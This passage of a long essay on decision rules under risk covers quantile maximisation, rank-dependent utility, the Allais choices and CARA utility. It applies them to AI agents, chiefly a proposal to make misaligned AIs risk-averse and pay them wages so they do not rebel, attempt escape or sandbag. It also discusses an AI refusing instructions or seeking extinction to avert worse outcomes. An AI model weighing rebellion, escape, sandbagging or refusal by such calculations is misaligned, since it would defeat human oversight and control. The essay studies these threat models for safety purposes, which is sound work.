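Armstrong also considered averaging more quantiles, spaced more finely. A commenter showed that the result then tends to the mean, if the mean exists. The staircase approaches the straight line r(p) = p. With 999 evenly spaced quantiles, plan C scores about 90 and wins. Armstrong noted that with enough quantiles the agent would pay "Pascal's mugger", a stranger who asks for a small sum and promises an absurdly large reward that will almost certainly never come. Another commenter asked what would make one compromise better than another, which the post doesn't really answer.

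Buchak would exclude the last three rules in the table. *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility* (Easwaran, 2026) explains that she requires r to be continuous and strictly increasing, so that improving any possible outcome always makes a gamble better. The median's r is flat everywhere except at its jump, which is why a median maximiser didn't care whether plan B lost $1,000 or $10. With r(p) = p², cutting the loss to $10 raises the plan's score from −635.68 to −2.08. Easwaran's extension allows infinite weight at a chosen rank, such as the worst outcome or the median. That rank then takes priority, but the other outcomes still count and the rule still respects dominance.

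Rank-dependent utility gives up ordinality, except in special cases such as the quantiles. The company with the customer database would therefore have to put numbers on its outcomes and choose r.

### Relaxing Independence

The economist John Quiggin introduced the rank-dependent formula in 1982. It transforms the probability of doing at least as well as a given outcome. Transforming each outcome's probability separately is more obvious, but Wakker argues in *Transforming Probabilities Without Violating Stochastic Dominance* that Quiggin's method is the sound one. Suppose an agent squares each outcome's probability. It then values an even chance of $10.00 or $10.01 at 0.25 × 10 + 0.25 × 10.01, or about 5, so it prefers a sure $10 even though the gamble never pays less. If it instead squares the probability of doing at least as well as each outcome, the gamble scores 10 + 0.25 × 0.01, slightly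 more than 10.

Quiggin kept a restricted form of Independence that applies only to gambles with the same list of probabilities, so their outcomes can be matched rank by rank. Quiggin and Wakker (1994) later made a minor repair to the axioms in *The Axiomatic Basis of Anticipated Utility*.

In *The Dual Theory of Choice under Risk* (1987), Menahem Yaari replaced Independence with a different axiom. In von Neumann and Morgenstern's Independence axiom, mixing two gambles means letting chance decide which one the agent plays. Yaari mixes the payments instead, so the agent holds, say, half of each gamble, with the good outcomes of one lined up with the good outcomes of the other. If the agent prefers one gamble to another, it must still do so after both are mixed with a third in this way. The resulting rule has linear utility, and r expresses the agent's whole attitude to risk, as in the calculations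 above.

In the Experimental Economics Center's (2006) version of the theorem, r must be continuous but may have flat stretches, so expected shortfall qualifies. A quantile also satisfies Yaari's version of Independence, and only the continuity requirement excludes it. A median maximiser therefore violates the usual Independence axiom but satisfies Yaari's version, which concerns mixed payments.

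David Schmeidler's *Subjective Probability and Expected Utility without Additivity* (1989) requires Independence only among acts that are comonotonic with one another. Two acts are comonotonic if no state has a better outcome than another state under one act and a worse outcome under the other. Shares in two umbrella makers are roughly comonotonic because both do well when it rains, whereas shares in an umbrella maker and an ice-cream seller are not.

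A coin flip shows why this restriction makes sense for a cautious agent. Suppose again that utility is linear and r(p) = p². A bet that pays $100 on heads is worth $25 to the agent, so it is indifferent between the bet and a sure $25. Now average each of these with a bet that pays $100 on tails. The bet on heads becomes a sure $50. The sure $25 becomes $12.50 on heads and $62.50 on tails, which is worth 12.5 + 0.25 × 50, or $25. The agent now prefers the sure $50, because the bet on tails hedges the bet on heads. If the added bet had paid on heads instead, both options would still be worth $25. *Choquet rank-dependent utility with an exogenous unambiguous source* (2025) explains the axiom by noting that an act comonotonic with two equally good acts cannot make one better than the other by hedging it.

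Rank-dependent utility differs from expected utility only in requiring comonotonic Independence rather than full Independence (Wakker, Erev and Weber 1994, *Comonotonic Independence*).

Like Rostek's agent without the Comparative Probability axiom, Schmeidler's agent has only a capacity, not ordinary probabilities. This makes its attitudes hard to interpret. If it gives little weight to winning when a coin lands heads, it may think heads is unlikely, or it may think heads is as likely as tails and be cautious. Buchak's axioms separate these possibilities. One axiom, Strong Comparative Probability, ensures that the agent's probabilities don't depend on which events happen to be good for it. Her other main axiom is about trade-offs, and one of her examples shows how it differs from its counterpart in expected utility.

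| Heads / tails | Compared with | Preference |
|---|---|---|
| $10 / $150 | $0 / $170 | indifferent |
| $110 / $150 | $100 / $170 | indifferent |
| $10 / $50 | $0 / $70 | indifferent |
| $110 / $50 | $100 / $70 | prefers the second |

In every row, the first gamble pays $10 more on heads and $20 less on tails. These preferences together violate expected utility theory. Under that theory, the first two rows imply that going from $0 to $10 is worth as much as going from $100 to $110, so the last two rows should agree. But heads is the better outcome in the last row and the worse one in the others. An agent with linear utility and r(0.5) = 1/3 has these preferences. It will give up $20 in its better outcome for $10 in its worse one, but it won't give up $20 in its worse outcome for $10 in its better one. Buchak's axiom requires consistent trade-offs only among gambles that rank the events in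 the same order.

### The Allais choices

The best-known evidence against Independence comes from the economist Maurice Allais, who published his examples in 1953. Buchak uses this version:

- L1: a 10% chance of $5 million, otherwise nothing
- L2: an 11% chance of $1 million, otherwise nothing
- L3: an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing
- L4: $1 million for sure

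Most people prefer L1 to L2 and L4 to L3. No expected-utility maximiser can have both preferences. Whatever the utilities, the difference in expected utility between L1 and L2 equals the difference between L3 and L4, because each pair swaps an 11% chance of $1 million for a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. If $0, $1 million and $5 million have utilities of 0, 1 and 2, the swap raises expected utility by 0.09 in both pairs, so the agent prefers L2 and L4.

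With the same utilities and r(p) = p², the scores are:

- L1: 0.1² × 2 = 0.02
- L2: 0.11² × 1 = 0.0121
- L3: 0.99² × 1 + 0.1² × 1 = 0.9901
- L4: 1

This agent prefers L1 to L2 and L4 to L3, as most people do. Lowering the chance of winning something from 11% to 10% reduces its decision weight by 0.0021. Lowering it from certainty to 99% reduces the weight by 0.0199, more than nine times as much. In Buchak's words, risk-averse agents like to "get to certainty".

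No quantile maximiser strictly prefers both L1 and L4, because the first preference requires a τ above 0.9 and the second a τ of at most 0.01. A median maximiser, for example, is indifferent within each pair. Rank-dependent utility therefore fits this pattern better than either expected utility or quantile maximisation does. But the pattern only shows what people choose, and their choices might be mistakes.

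### Attitude to risk as a third element

Buchak argues that they are not mistakes. She begins with two people who prefer $50 for sure to an even chance of $100 or nothing. Alice needs exactly $50 for a bus ticket and has little use for more. Bob gets as much from the second $50 as from the first, but would rather be sure of something than risk ending up with nothing. Expected-utility theory must represent both of them with a concave utility function, which describes Alice well but seems to misdescribe Bob.

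On Buchak's view, an agent choosing means to an end makes three judgements. It judges how much it values each outcome (desire), how likely each action is to produce each outcome (belief), and whether to secure something decent or try for something excellent when it can't do both. The function r represents the third judgement. This judgement isn't a belief, since Bob doesn't think he is unlucky, and it isn't a desire for any particular outcome. Expected utility theory in effect requires everyone to use r(p) = p. Buchak thinks rationality permits different choices of r, just as it permits different utility functions.

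She also cites a theorem by the economist Matthew Rabin. If an expected-utility maximiser with a concave utility function turns down an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110 at every level of wealth, it must also turn down an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any sum, however large. Hardly anyone is that cautious. A rank-dependent agent with linear utility and r(0.5) = 0.47 turns down the small bet, which scores −1.3, but accepts an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining $1,200, which scores 34.

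The usual objection is that such an agent values outcomes inconsistently. An extra $10 on heads compensates for losing $20 on tails in one gamble but not in another, although the coin and the sums are the same. Buchak replies that the outcomes have kept their value but changed their rank in the gamble. She compares this to thinking it fair to take $20 from the richest person to give $10 to the poorest, but not the other way round. Her reply explains what the agent is doing and shows that it isn't confused about money or probability, but it doesn't show that an agent should treat the outcomes of a gamble like the people in a society. The poorest person in a society is actually poor, whereas only one outcome of a gamble happens, and a defender of Independence will say that the others then no longer matter.

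Defenders of expected utility can also try to accommodate Bob by redescribing the outcomes. *Risk and Rationality*, a review of Buchak's 2013 book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, lists this among the three standard responses to Allais, alongside calling the preferences irrational and giving up expected utility. Ending up with nothing may be worse after turning down a sure million than after a long shot. If so, L3 and L1 have different worst outcomes, and the contradiction disappears. This seems right for somebody who would feel terrible regret. But Bob may feel none, and in his case the redescription seems to serve only to save the theory. If utilities can change whenever a choice fails to fit, the theory rules out very little.

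The formula can also make an agent pay to avoid a random choice between two options that it considers equally good. With r(p) = p², we saw that the agent is indifferent between a sure $25 and a coin flip for $100 or nothing. Suppose a second coin decides which of the two it gets. It now faces a 25% chance of nothing, a 50% chance of $25 and a 25% chance of $100, which scores 0.5625 × 25 + 0.0625 × 75, or 18.75. The agent would pay up to $6.25 to avoid the second coin flip. This is hard to defend, and money-pump arguments exploit this sort of behaviour. Some philosophers prefer a rival theory that weights outcomes by how good they are instead of by their rank, partly because it avoids this problem.

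### Whose attitude should an agent have?

If Buchak is right, a person may choose any reasonable r. But when an AI agent acts for somebody else, its designer has to decide whose attitude to risk it should have. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) addresses this question in three papers, written for the research organisation Rethink Priorities with funding from OpenAI.

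They start from evidence that most people are risk-averse. In one set of experiments they cite, 56–81% of participants were risk-averse, depending on the condition, and only 13–29% were risk-neutral. An agent that maximised the expected payoff would often make choices its user would reject.

In their example, Nate and Kate both value dinner at a fashionable restaurant more than twice as much as dinner at a mediocre one. Both think they have a 50% chance of getting a table at the fashionable restaurant, which takes no reservations. Nate goes there anyway, while Kate books the mediocre one. An assistant that knew only their utilities and probabilities would choose the same restaurant for both and disappoint one of them. If going without dinner has a utility of 0, the mediocre dinner 1 and the fashionable one 2.1, Kate's choice is consistent with any r(0.5) below about 0.476.

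The case for matching the user's attitude to risk is strongest when the agent is a representative, such as an assistant that sends emails and arranges meetings in the user's name. People expect a representative to act as they would, and they may refuse to take responsibility for an action far riskier or more timid than they would have taken themselves. Some people also care about the risks as well as the results. Suppose a financial adviser secretly bets a cautious client's retirement savings on a long shot, and wins. The client has lost nothing if they care only about money, but the adviser has wronged them if they also care about not taking such risks.

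But some users are reckless. Nobody should build a self-driving car that copies a driver who likes to go 30 miles per hour over the limit and cut across lanes, since other people would bear much of the risk. Even when only the user stands to lose, Clatterbuck and colleagues doubt that a developer should offer a financial agent that would put all the user's money into lottery tickets or fashionable cryptocurrencies. Developers have a duty of care to users and third parties, and may be legally liable. One option is to match the user's attitude to risk within limits.

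On balance they favour a more restrictive approach, in which developers offer a menu of agents with fixed attitudes to risk and publish each one's track record. Part of the reason is practical, since people's choices between hypothetical gambles are a poor guide to their actual behaviour. They also advise against treating any formal theory, Buchak's included, as the truth about a user. Instead, they suggest asking users to rate their willingness to take risks from 0 to 10 and matching them to a broad category. This seems sensible, because users can say whether they are cautious but few could draw their own weighting function.

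When the user's attitude to risk is unknown, Buchak recommends choosing as if they had the most risk-avoidant attitude within reason. For example, if the seatbelts in a carpool are broken, the driver needs everyone's permission to set off anyway, but doesn't need permission to be late because of the repair. Clatterbuck and colleagues are less sure, because an over-cautious agent deprives its user of possible gains, and treating those gains as less important than losses already assumes a good deal of risk aversion.

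Matching can also be ambiguous, because the same user may be cautious about different things. Clatterbuck and colleagues reproduce a broker's illustration of how $10,000 would have grown between 1970 and 2014. A conservative portfolio would have reached about $390,000, with a maximum loss of 14% along the way, and an aggressive one about $892,000, with a maximum loss of 44%. Someone who fears both losses this year and being poor in retirement has given the agent conflicting instructions, and the agent has to know which fear matters more.

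## The case for keeping expected utility with diminishing returns

An agent can also be cautious through its utility function alone, without rank-dependent weights. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs*, by the philosophers Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill, recommends this approach to AI companies. Of the gambles an AI might take, they worry most about rebellion.

Suppose a company trains a misaligned AI, one with goals its developers didn't intend, such as making paperclips. If it openly starts making them, the developers will modify it or shut it down, so it has little to lose by trying to seize control. Forethought proposes to give it something to lose by paying it a wage that it can spend as it likes, subject to some vetting. But if the AI is risk-neutral and thinks a rebellion has a 50% chance of winning it the universe, only an offer of more than half the universe will stop it. Nobody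 would want to offer that much, and the AI would have little reason to believe anyone who did.

Carl Shulman explored this idea in 2010. In *Risk-averse preferences as an AGI safety technique*, a talk on joint work with Shulman, Salamon starts with a young AI that is stuck in a box and thinks an escape attempt has an 80% chance of success. Forethought adds a specific utility function and calculates what the wage would have to be.

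### Constant absolute risk aversion

The function is called constant absolute risk aversion, or CARA:

u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw)

Here w is the agent's wealth, including the present value of its future pay, and α measures how cautious the agent is. Forethought's main example uses α = 0.01, with wealth in dollars. For an agent that starts with nothing, $10 has a utility of 0.095, $100 has 0.632 and $500 has 0.993. The whole universe has a utility of just under 1. But utility has no lower limit, and it falls faster as losses grow.

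If the payoffs of the three-plan menu go to this agent, it takes plan A:

| Plan | Expected utility | Equally good sure amount |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.095 | $10 |
| B | −8,810 | −$908 |
| C | 0.01 | $1.01 |

The CARA agent satisfies all four axioms, yet it rejects plan C however large the prize, because a 1% chance can never add more than 0.01 to its expected utility. The rank-dependent agent with linear utility and r(p) = p², by contrast, switched to plan C once the prize passed $100,000. If α is below about 0.001, the CARA agent does take plan C, but no positive α makes it take plan B.

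A CARA agent's choices don't depend on how rich it is. If it already has wealth w, a payoff of x gives it a utility of 1 − e^(−αw) × e^(−αx), and the factor e^(−αw) is the same for every option. The agent with α = 0.01 prefers $40 for sure to an even chance of $100 or nothing, whatever it owns. With $1,000, the earlier agent with square-root utility would switch to the gamble, which has an expected utility of 32.39, compared with 32.25 for the sure $40.

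All this concerns the AI's own resources. Forethought wants an AI to be less cautious with its employer's money, and it points to hedge funds, which structure bonuses so that traders who are cautious with their own wealth make nearly risk-neutral decisions with the fund's money. Similarly, a CARA agent that would choose plan A for itself could be paid to choose plan C for a client.

### The price of cooperation

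Let q be the AI's estimate of the chance that a rebellion would succeed, and p its estimate of the chance that humans would pay what they promised if it cooperated. A failed rebellion and a broken promise both leave it with nothing. A successful rebellion has a utility of almost exactly 1, so rebelling has an expected utility of q. Cooperating for a payment of x has an expected utility of p(1 − e^(−αx)). The AI therefore cooperates if

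x > (1/α) × ln(p / (p − q))

With p = 51%, q = 50% and α = 0.01, this comes to 100 × ln 51, or $393.18, which Forethought rounds up to $394. The AI therefore prefers a 51% chance of $394 to a 50% chance of the universe.

Some payment is enough whenever p is greater than q, and the logarithm keeps it small unless p and q are extremely close. If the AI's trust in the payment were 50.1% instead of 51%, the payment needed would rise only to about $622. At a discount rate of 10% a year, $394 is equivalent to a wage of roughly 10 cents a day. Forethought suggests paying tens or even thousands of times more than this, partly in case the company has misjudged the AI and partly because the AI's interests may matter morally. It would also pay each running copy separately, in case the copies don't care about one another's income.

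Payment could also discourage sandbagging, where an AI deliberately does worse than it can. Suppose a piece of safety work would lower a rebellion's chance of success from 50% to 49%. A risk-neutral AI would demand almost 2% of the universe to do the work properly, while the CARA agent would do it for about $2.

The value of α doesn't have to be exact. With α = 0.000001, the AI is close to risk-neutral about everyday sums, so it is roughly indifferent between $1,000 for sure and an even chance of $2,001 or nothing. It still cooperates for about $3.9 million, or about $1,000 a day, which a company might well pay for the labour of a superhuman AI.

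### Why CARA and not rank-dependent utility

Forethought gives four reasons, of unequal strength, for preferring CARA to rank-dependent utility. CARA utility is bounded above, its choices don't depend on wealth or background risk, trainers can easily tell which choices to reward, and it isn't open to the usual money pumps.

The $394 figure depends mainly on the upper bound on utility. Diminishing returns alone would not be enough, since an agent with square-root utility would still demand 96% of the universe. But a rank-dependent agent can have bounded utility too. If it combines the CARA function with r(p) = p², it cooperates for about $325, less than the expected-utility maximiser. So the calculation supports choosing a bounded utility function, but it doesn't settle which of the two theories to use.

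Forethought's description of constant absolute risk aversion (CARA) as the only kind of risk aversion that ignores wealth is true only within expected utility theory. Adding $1,000 to every outcome also leaves the choices of a rank-dependent agent with linear utility unchanged, because the ranks of the outcomes and the gaps between them stay the same.

Background risk, by contrast, can change a rank-dependent agent's choices. The agent with linear utility and r(p) = p² was indifferent between a sure $25 and a coin flip for $100 or nothing. Suppose it also holds a second, independent coin flip with the same prizes. Taking the $25 now gives it an even chance of $25 or $125, which scores 50. Taking the first coin flip gives it a 25% chance of nothing, a 50% chance of $100 and a 25% chance of $200, which scores 62.5. It now strictly prefers the coin flip, although the two options themselves are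 the same as before. For a CARA agent, an independent background gamble multiplies the exponential term of every option by the same number, so their ranking doesn't change.

Under constant absolute risk aversion (CARA), the right choice doesn't depend on how much wealth the AI thinks it has, what it expects to earn later, or whether it counts other copies' resources as its own. This matters to anyone who wants to train an AI by rewarding the right choices, because the trainer can't see any of these things. With rank-dependent utility, the right choice may depend on gambles that the trainer knows nothing about.

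CARA is a form of expected utility, so it satisfies Independence and avoids the money pumps that rely on violating it. Rank-dependent utility gives up Independence, and Forethought, in comments on its newsletter, says it thinks Scott Garrabrant's "geometric rationality" does too. It adds that arguments from long runs of gambles, or from many copies of one agent, don't move a CARA agent towards risk neutrality. A CARA agent would therefore have no obvious reason to abandon its risk aversion, even if it seemed foolishly timid to us. Real AIs could only approximate CARA, and the approximation might be exploitable, but that is true of any rule that is hard to compute.

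### Rebellion under the other rules

Forethought's paper doesn't consider quantile maximisers. Of the figures below, only the $394 comes from the paper, but the others follow from the same set-up. Each figure is the payment above which the agent cooperates, and "the prize" is whatever a successful rebellion would bring.

| Rule | Trust 51%, success 50% | Trust 99%, success 52% | Trust 90%, success 52% |
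|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 98% of the prize | 53% of the prize | 58% of the prize |
| CARA, α = 0.01 | $394 | $75 | $86 |
| Linear utility, r(p) = p² | 96% of the prize | 28% of the prize | 33% of the prize |
| CARA utility, r(p) = p² | $325 | $32 | $41 |
| Expected shortfall, τ = 0.5 | any payment will do | 4% of the prize | 5% of the prize |
| Median | any payment will do | the whole prize | the whole prize |
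| 0.1-quantile | indifferent | any payment will do | indifferent |

The median maximiser is the most alarming agent in the table. If a rebellion has a 50% chance of success, the median outcome of rebelling is nothing (on the lower convention), so the agent will cooperate if offered a cent. At 52%, the median outcome is the whole prize, so the agent rebels unless someone offers it at least as much. It ignores the 48% chance of ending up with nothing, just as it ignored the 40% chance of losing $1,000 in plan B.

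A lower τ helps up to a point. The 0.1-quantile maximiser cooperates for a cent if it is 99% sure of being paid. But if it thinks the chance of being paid and the chance of a successful rebellion are both 90% or less, the 0.1-quantile is zero either way, and the agent is indifferent however large the payment. A second quantile could break the tie, but it would have to be chosen carefully. With 90% trust and a 52% chance of successful rebellion, the agent would cooperate if the second quantile were the 0.3-quantile but rebel if it were the median. A penalty for failed rebellion would also break the tie, in favour of cooperation, because the 0.1-quantile of rebelling would then be below zero.

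An AI's choice between rebelling and cooperating depends on how likely a rebellion is to succeed and how likely the AI is to be paid for cooperating. A quantile maximiser compares each probability with a fixed threshold, 1 − τ, whereas a CARA agent compares the two with each other. Suppose a rebellion has a 91% chance of success and the AI is 99.9% sure of being paid. The 0.1-quantile maximiser rebels because 91% exceeds its 90% threshold, but the CARA agent cooperates for about $242. No company could measure an AI's confidence to within a percentage point or two, but it can cover such errors with a CARA agent by paying more, as long as payment remains more likely than a successful rebellion. If the AI is a quantile maximiser, a small error near the threshold can make any affordable payment useless.

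This is a strong argument against using quantiles for this purpose, but a weaker one against rank-dependent utility, which does about as well as CARA here once its utility is bounded.

### Where the scheme breaks down

No wage will deter an AI that thinks a rebellion is more likely to succeed than humans are to pay. Forethought accepts this and hopes instead that payment will work on earlier, weaker AIs, or on the same AI earlier in training. Such an AI might suspect that an apparent chance to take over is a test. The company could pay it to reveal its real goals and to help make later AIs safe. Thornley adds that the AI can be fairly powerful before the scheme fails. A salary with a present value of $800 has a utility of 0.9997, so an AI that fully trusts its employer would rebel only if it put its chance of success above 99.97%.

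An AI can also be too cautious to cooperate. Forethought gives the example of an AI that can either steal $10 with a 99% chance of getting away with it, or cooperate for a 51% chance of $394. If its risk aversion, α, is 0.01, it cooperates. If α is above about 0.07, it steals, because $10 already gives it most of the utility it could ever have.

Even at α = 0.01, the CARA agent is extremely risk-averse when it has something to lose. To get the extra $2 that plan B pays over plan A if it succeeds, a risk-neutral agent would accept about a 1-in-500 chance of losing $1,000, while the CARA agent would accept only about a 1-in-1.2-million chance. In an example from Forethought, an AI that likes blue paperclips and hates red ones gives up a near-certainty of any number of blue ones to avoid a 1-in-100-million chance of 2,000 red ones. The red paperclips have a utility of about −485 million, so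 even that small chance lowers expected utility by about 4.9, and no gain can raise it by more than 1.

Forethought argues that the chance to prevent a disaster need not lead such an AI to seize power, because the AI cares almost as much about softening a disaster as about preventing it. Suppose there is a 20% chance of those 2,000 red paperclips, which a successful takeover would prevent and a payment of $394 would offset only a little. If the AI rebels, it faces a 10% chance of the full disaster, since the rebellion fails half the time. If it cooperates, the chance is 9.8%, since it goes unpaid 49% of the time. The AI cooperates because the softened disaster is only about 2% as bad for it as the full one.

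An AI refusing instructions is a harder problem. An AI that cared only about human welfare might reject a plan that would almost certainly do enormous good, because the plan slightly raised the risk of a hellish future. It might even try to drive humanity extinct to prevent something worse. Paying the AI helps here too, if it can use the money to make a disaster less severe. An AI that is 90% sure it can do this will tolerate roughly a tenfold increase in the risk. But where the risk starts out tiny, an instruction could easily multiply it by 1,000, and the AI would have to be more than 99.9% sure to accept that increase.

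Forethought therefore advises companies not to combine CARA with the goal of maximising welfare without constraints. It thinks CARA suits an AI whose goal is to follow instructions within limits, because the worst outcome for that AI would be its own gross disobedience. This advice is sensible, but the scheme is meant for AIs that don't end up with the goals their developers chose. If training fails and the AI's goal is welfare, or something stranger, the AI will be extremely averse to small risks to that goal.

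### Objections from the comment threads

Some readers thought that AIs should be less cautious. In a comment that Zach Stein-Perlman reposted under Forethought's announcement on the EA Forum, a critic argued that humanity might gain from takeover attempts that are very unlikely to succeed, because a failed attempt would be clear evidence of danger. Cautious AIs might instead wait, or take deals, until they were strong enough to win. Thornley answered that a risk-neutral AI would attempt a takeover only if it had some real chance of success, perhaps above 1%, and that this is a lot to risk for a warning. A company could instead give a cautious AI some money and see whether it bought paperclips. That would be safer, though the result would probably frighten governments less than a takeover attempt would.

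In the same discussion, Michael Dickens raised the more basic doubt that nobody knows how to give a superintelligent AI any particular preferences. He argued that developers who learned how to make one risk-averse would presumably also be able to stop it from wanting to cover the universe in paperclips. Thornley claims only that risk aversion has a good enough chance of surviving training to be worth trying, and a better chance in AIs short of superintelligence. Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) provide some early support for this in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, where they found that caution learned on small gambles partly carries over to enormous ones.

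Alex Mallen objected that a company can only buy work as good as it can measure, which is a serious limitation for safety research. His related proposal, *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences*, suggests that developers satisfy whatever preferences an AI happens to have that take few resources to satisfy, as long as they don't catch it behaving dangerously. He would put good goals first and treat risk aversion as a fallback. Thornley agrees with that order, and for work that is hard to judge, he would pay a basic wage now and a bonus later if humanity survives and approves of the results.

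The upper bound on utility that lets a small wage deter rebellion also limits how much a bonus can motivate the AI. Thornley concedes that an AI with $500 already has 99.3% of its maximum utility, so a bonus can add at most 0.7%. The AI would not propose even an excellent safety plan if doing so created a 0.7% risk of losing its basic wage, for instance because reviewers might mistake the plan for sabotage. He suggests promising the wage almost regardless of what the AI proposes, or cutting it to $100. At $100 the AI has a utility of 0.632, which leaves more room for a bonus and still outweighs a 63% chance of successful rebellion. The company then has to trade off the AI's reluctance to rebel against its incentive to do good work.

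Another commenter pointed out that the developer could stop paying the AI at any time. That risk adds up over the years, and a single dangerous escape attempt might come to look safer than staying. Thornley replies that a CARA agent is in effect short-sighted. Whatever it already has, it badly wants about another $400 and cares little about anything beyond that. At $10 a day it will earn that in 40 days, and an escape attempt would put that money at risk. This reply works only while the AI thinks the developer is very unlikely to stop paying within those 40 days.

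## Extreme outcomes, heavy tails and errors in the objective

A CARA agent's choices depend on its utility function, which its designer may get wrong. People who favour quantiles often call them robust, and they are robust to mistakes about the size of extreme payoffs, which do little damage to the agent's choices. They are much less robust to mistakes about probabilities, or to an objective that fails to capture what the designer wanted.

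### Errors in the payoffs

Cutting the prize in plan C did not change any quantile maximiser's choice. For the same reason, misreading an extreme payoff by any factor does not change such an agent's choice, as long as the payoff stays on the same side of the quantile.

Quantiles also exist for gambles that have no finite mean. In the St Petersburg game, a casino tosses a coin until it lands heads. It pays $2 if heads comes on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third, and so on. Each possible length of the game adds $1 to the mean, so the mean is infinite and a mean maximiser would pay any price to play. The median is $2. The Cauchy distribution looks like an ordinary bell curve, but it has no mean because both of its tails are too heavy. The average of a thousand draws from it is as widely scattered as a single draw. Its median is the middle of the bell.

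*Median utility rather than mean?* counts both cases in the median's favour. One commenter replied that no casino could offer the uncapped game, because it would run out of money. Another answered that a capped game is still troubling. With a cap of 40 tosses, a mean maximiser would pay up to $40 for a game that returns more than that only about 3% of the time.

The first commenter's remedy was logarithmic utility, which makes the uncapped game worth $4 to an agent with no other wealth. That works for this game, but expected logarithmic utility can also be infinite if the prizes grow fast enough. A bounded utility function gives every gamble a finite expected utility, including one with Cauchy-distributed payoffs. So these examples are a good argument against unbounded utility, but they don't show that averaging is a mistake.

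### Pascal's mugging

Suppose Pascal's mugger, the stranger who promises an absurdly large reward, asks for $5. If the agent values every dollar equally and gives the promise a one-in-a-trillion chance of being true, it will pay if the promised reward is above $5 trillion, and the mugger can always promise more.

A median maximiser refuses to pay if it thinks the mugger is less than 50% likely to deliver, because paying then lowers its median outcome by $5, whatever the mugger promises.

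Some people would rather correct the probabilities. If the agent's confidence in a promise falls at least as fast as the promised reward grows, the mugger gains nothing by promising more. One of the essay's commenters defended this reply, but another objected that a few symbols are enough to write down an enormous number, so a probability based on a claim's simplicity won't fall fast enough. If it did, the agent would have to reject a simple, well-confirmed theory of physics just because the theory implied that somebody could affect a vast number of people.

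A further objection is that the median maximiser refuses the mugging for the wrong reason. Another commenter pointed out that when it considers the mugging and the seatbelt in isolation, it turns down both, because each offers only a small chance of making a large difference in exchange for a small, certain loss. The commenter also imagined a button that kills the agent with 49% probability and otherwise pays it $5. A median maximiser presses the button if this is the only choice it will ever make. Armstrong conceded that the median does badly on isolated problems, and relied instead on having the agent make a single choice of policy.

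A defender of the median claimed that maximising it produces better outcomes at least half the time. This is true when the alternative has a guaranteed outcome, but not in general. Suppose one gamble pays 10 with 51% probability and −10 otherwise, while a second, independent gamble pays 9 with 51% probability and 11 otherwise. The first has the higher median (10 versus 9), but it does better only about 26% of the time.

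An agent that maximises expected utility can refuse the mugger and still wear a seatbelt if its utility has an upper bound. For the CARA agent with α = 0.01 and no other wealth, losing $5 lowers utility by about 0.05, and no reward can raise it by more than 1. The agent therefore pays only if it assigns at least a 4.9% probability to the mugger delivering the reward. It also wears a seatbelt, because even if dying were no worse than losing $1,000, a one-in-a-million chance of death would lower its expected utility by 0.022, while a cent's worth of inconvenience would lower it by only 0.0001.

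But CARA utility has no lower bound, so a mugger who makes threats will do better than one who makes promises. If the agent sees a 1-in-10²⁰ chance that refusing to pay will cost it $5,000, it will pay up to $397 to remove that chance. A median maximiser ignores the threat. For an expected-utility maximiser to do the same, its utility function needs a lower bound as well as an upper one, and then it will care little about the difference between a terrible outcome and a far worse one.

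### Disasters below the quantile

The median maximiser ignores real dangers, such as the loss in plan B, for the same reason that it ignores the mugger. As one commenter observed, preventing outliers from distorting a statistic means ignoring them. The policy from the comment thread can lead to one pony, two ponies or a universe of paperclips. If it gives a 51% chance of two ponies and a 49% chance of paperclips, the median outcome is two ponies, so a median maximiser prefers it to one pony for certain. With τ = 0.01 the agent would reject that policy, but would still accept a 0.9% chance of paperclips to get the second pony.

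This also affects what the agent does after something has gone wrong. One commenter argued that house insurance is worthless to a median maximiser if losing the house puts it in the bottom half of outcomes with or without a payout. If an AI agent has deleted a customer database, and that outcome was already below the median of its policy, maximising the median gives it no reason to spare the backups. An agent that recalculated its median after the accident would have a reason to spare them, but it would no longer be following the single lifelong policy on which Armstrong's defence depends.

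Rostek's warning against using the rule where the spread of outcomes matters therefore applies to many of the decisions that worry people when they give an AI agent access to money or infrastructure.

### Errors in the probabilities

Since a quantile takes no account of how bad the bad outcomes are, it depends heavily on getting their probability right. Here is how three rules value plan B when different facts about it change:

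| Plan B | Mean | Median | Expected shortfall, τ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| As stated | −392.8 | 12 | −797.6 |
| Loss of $1 million | −399,992.8 | 12 | −799,997.6 |
| 49% chance of loss | −483.9 | 12 | −979.8 |
| 50% chance of loss | −494 | −1,000 | −1,000 |

When the chance of loss rises from 49% to 50%, the mean falls by about 10 and the median by 1,012. Suppose the agent estimates this chance by watching 100 trials of the plan. If the true chance is 40%, the agent will see 50 or more losses about 3% of the time and wrongly conclude that the median is −1,000. If the true chance is 45%, it will make this mistake about 18% of the time.

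Means are sensitive to probabilities too, especially those of extreme outcomes. If plan C's chance of success is 0.1% instead of 1%, its mean falls from 100 to 10, no better than plan A. Few people could tell these probabilities apart for something that has never happened. The median maximiser doesn't need to, because plan C's median is 0 either way. The median's sensitivity is concentrated at one point in the distribution. This is an advantage when many similar outcomes lie around that point, but in plan B no outcomes lie between a loss of $1,000 and a gain of $12.

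### Value at Risk and expected shortfall

Banks have long faced the same problem. Value at Risk (VaR) is a quantile of a portfolio's losses, such as the loss it exceeds only 1% of the time. The main alternative is expected shortfall. According to Rostek, practitioners typically use VaR to limit which portfolios they may choose, then maximise the mean within that limit.

Cont, Deguest and Scandolo (2010) make the statistical case for VaR in *Robustness and sensitivity analysis of risk measurement procedures*. They point out that nobody knows the true distribution of losses, so a bank has to estimate it before applying any measure of risk. From 1,000 loss scenarios for a portfolio of derivatives, they calculated a 99% VaR of about $8.9 million and a 99% expected shortfall of about $9.3 million. Then they added one more scenario and varied its size. Once the new loss was large enough, increasing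 it further didn't change VaR, but expected shortfall kept rising.

Their general result uses a definition from statistics, under which an estimate is robust if a small change in the true distribution produces only a small change in the spread of estimates, however large the sample. VaR estimated directly from past data is robust whenever the quantile is unique. The estimate of plan B's median is therefore not robust when its chance of loss is exactly 50%, because any number from −1,000 to 12 could then serve as the median. Estimates of expected shortfall are not robust either.

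Even where VaR is robust, it may not be stable. Adding a small share of new data at a value z changes VaR at a rate of

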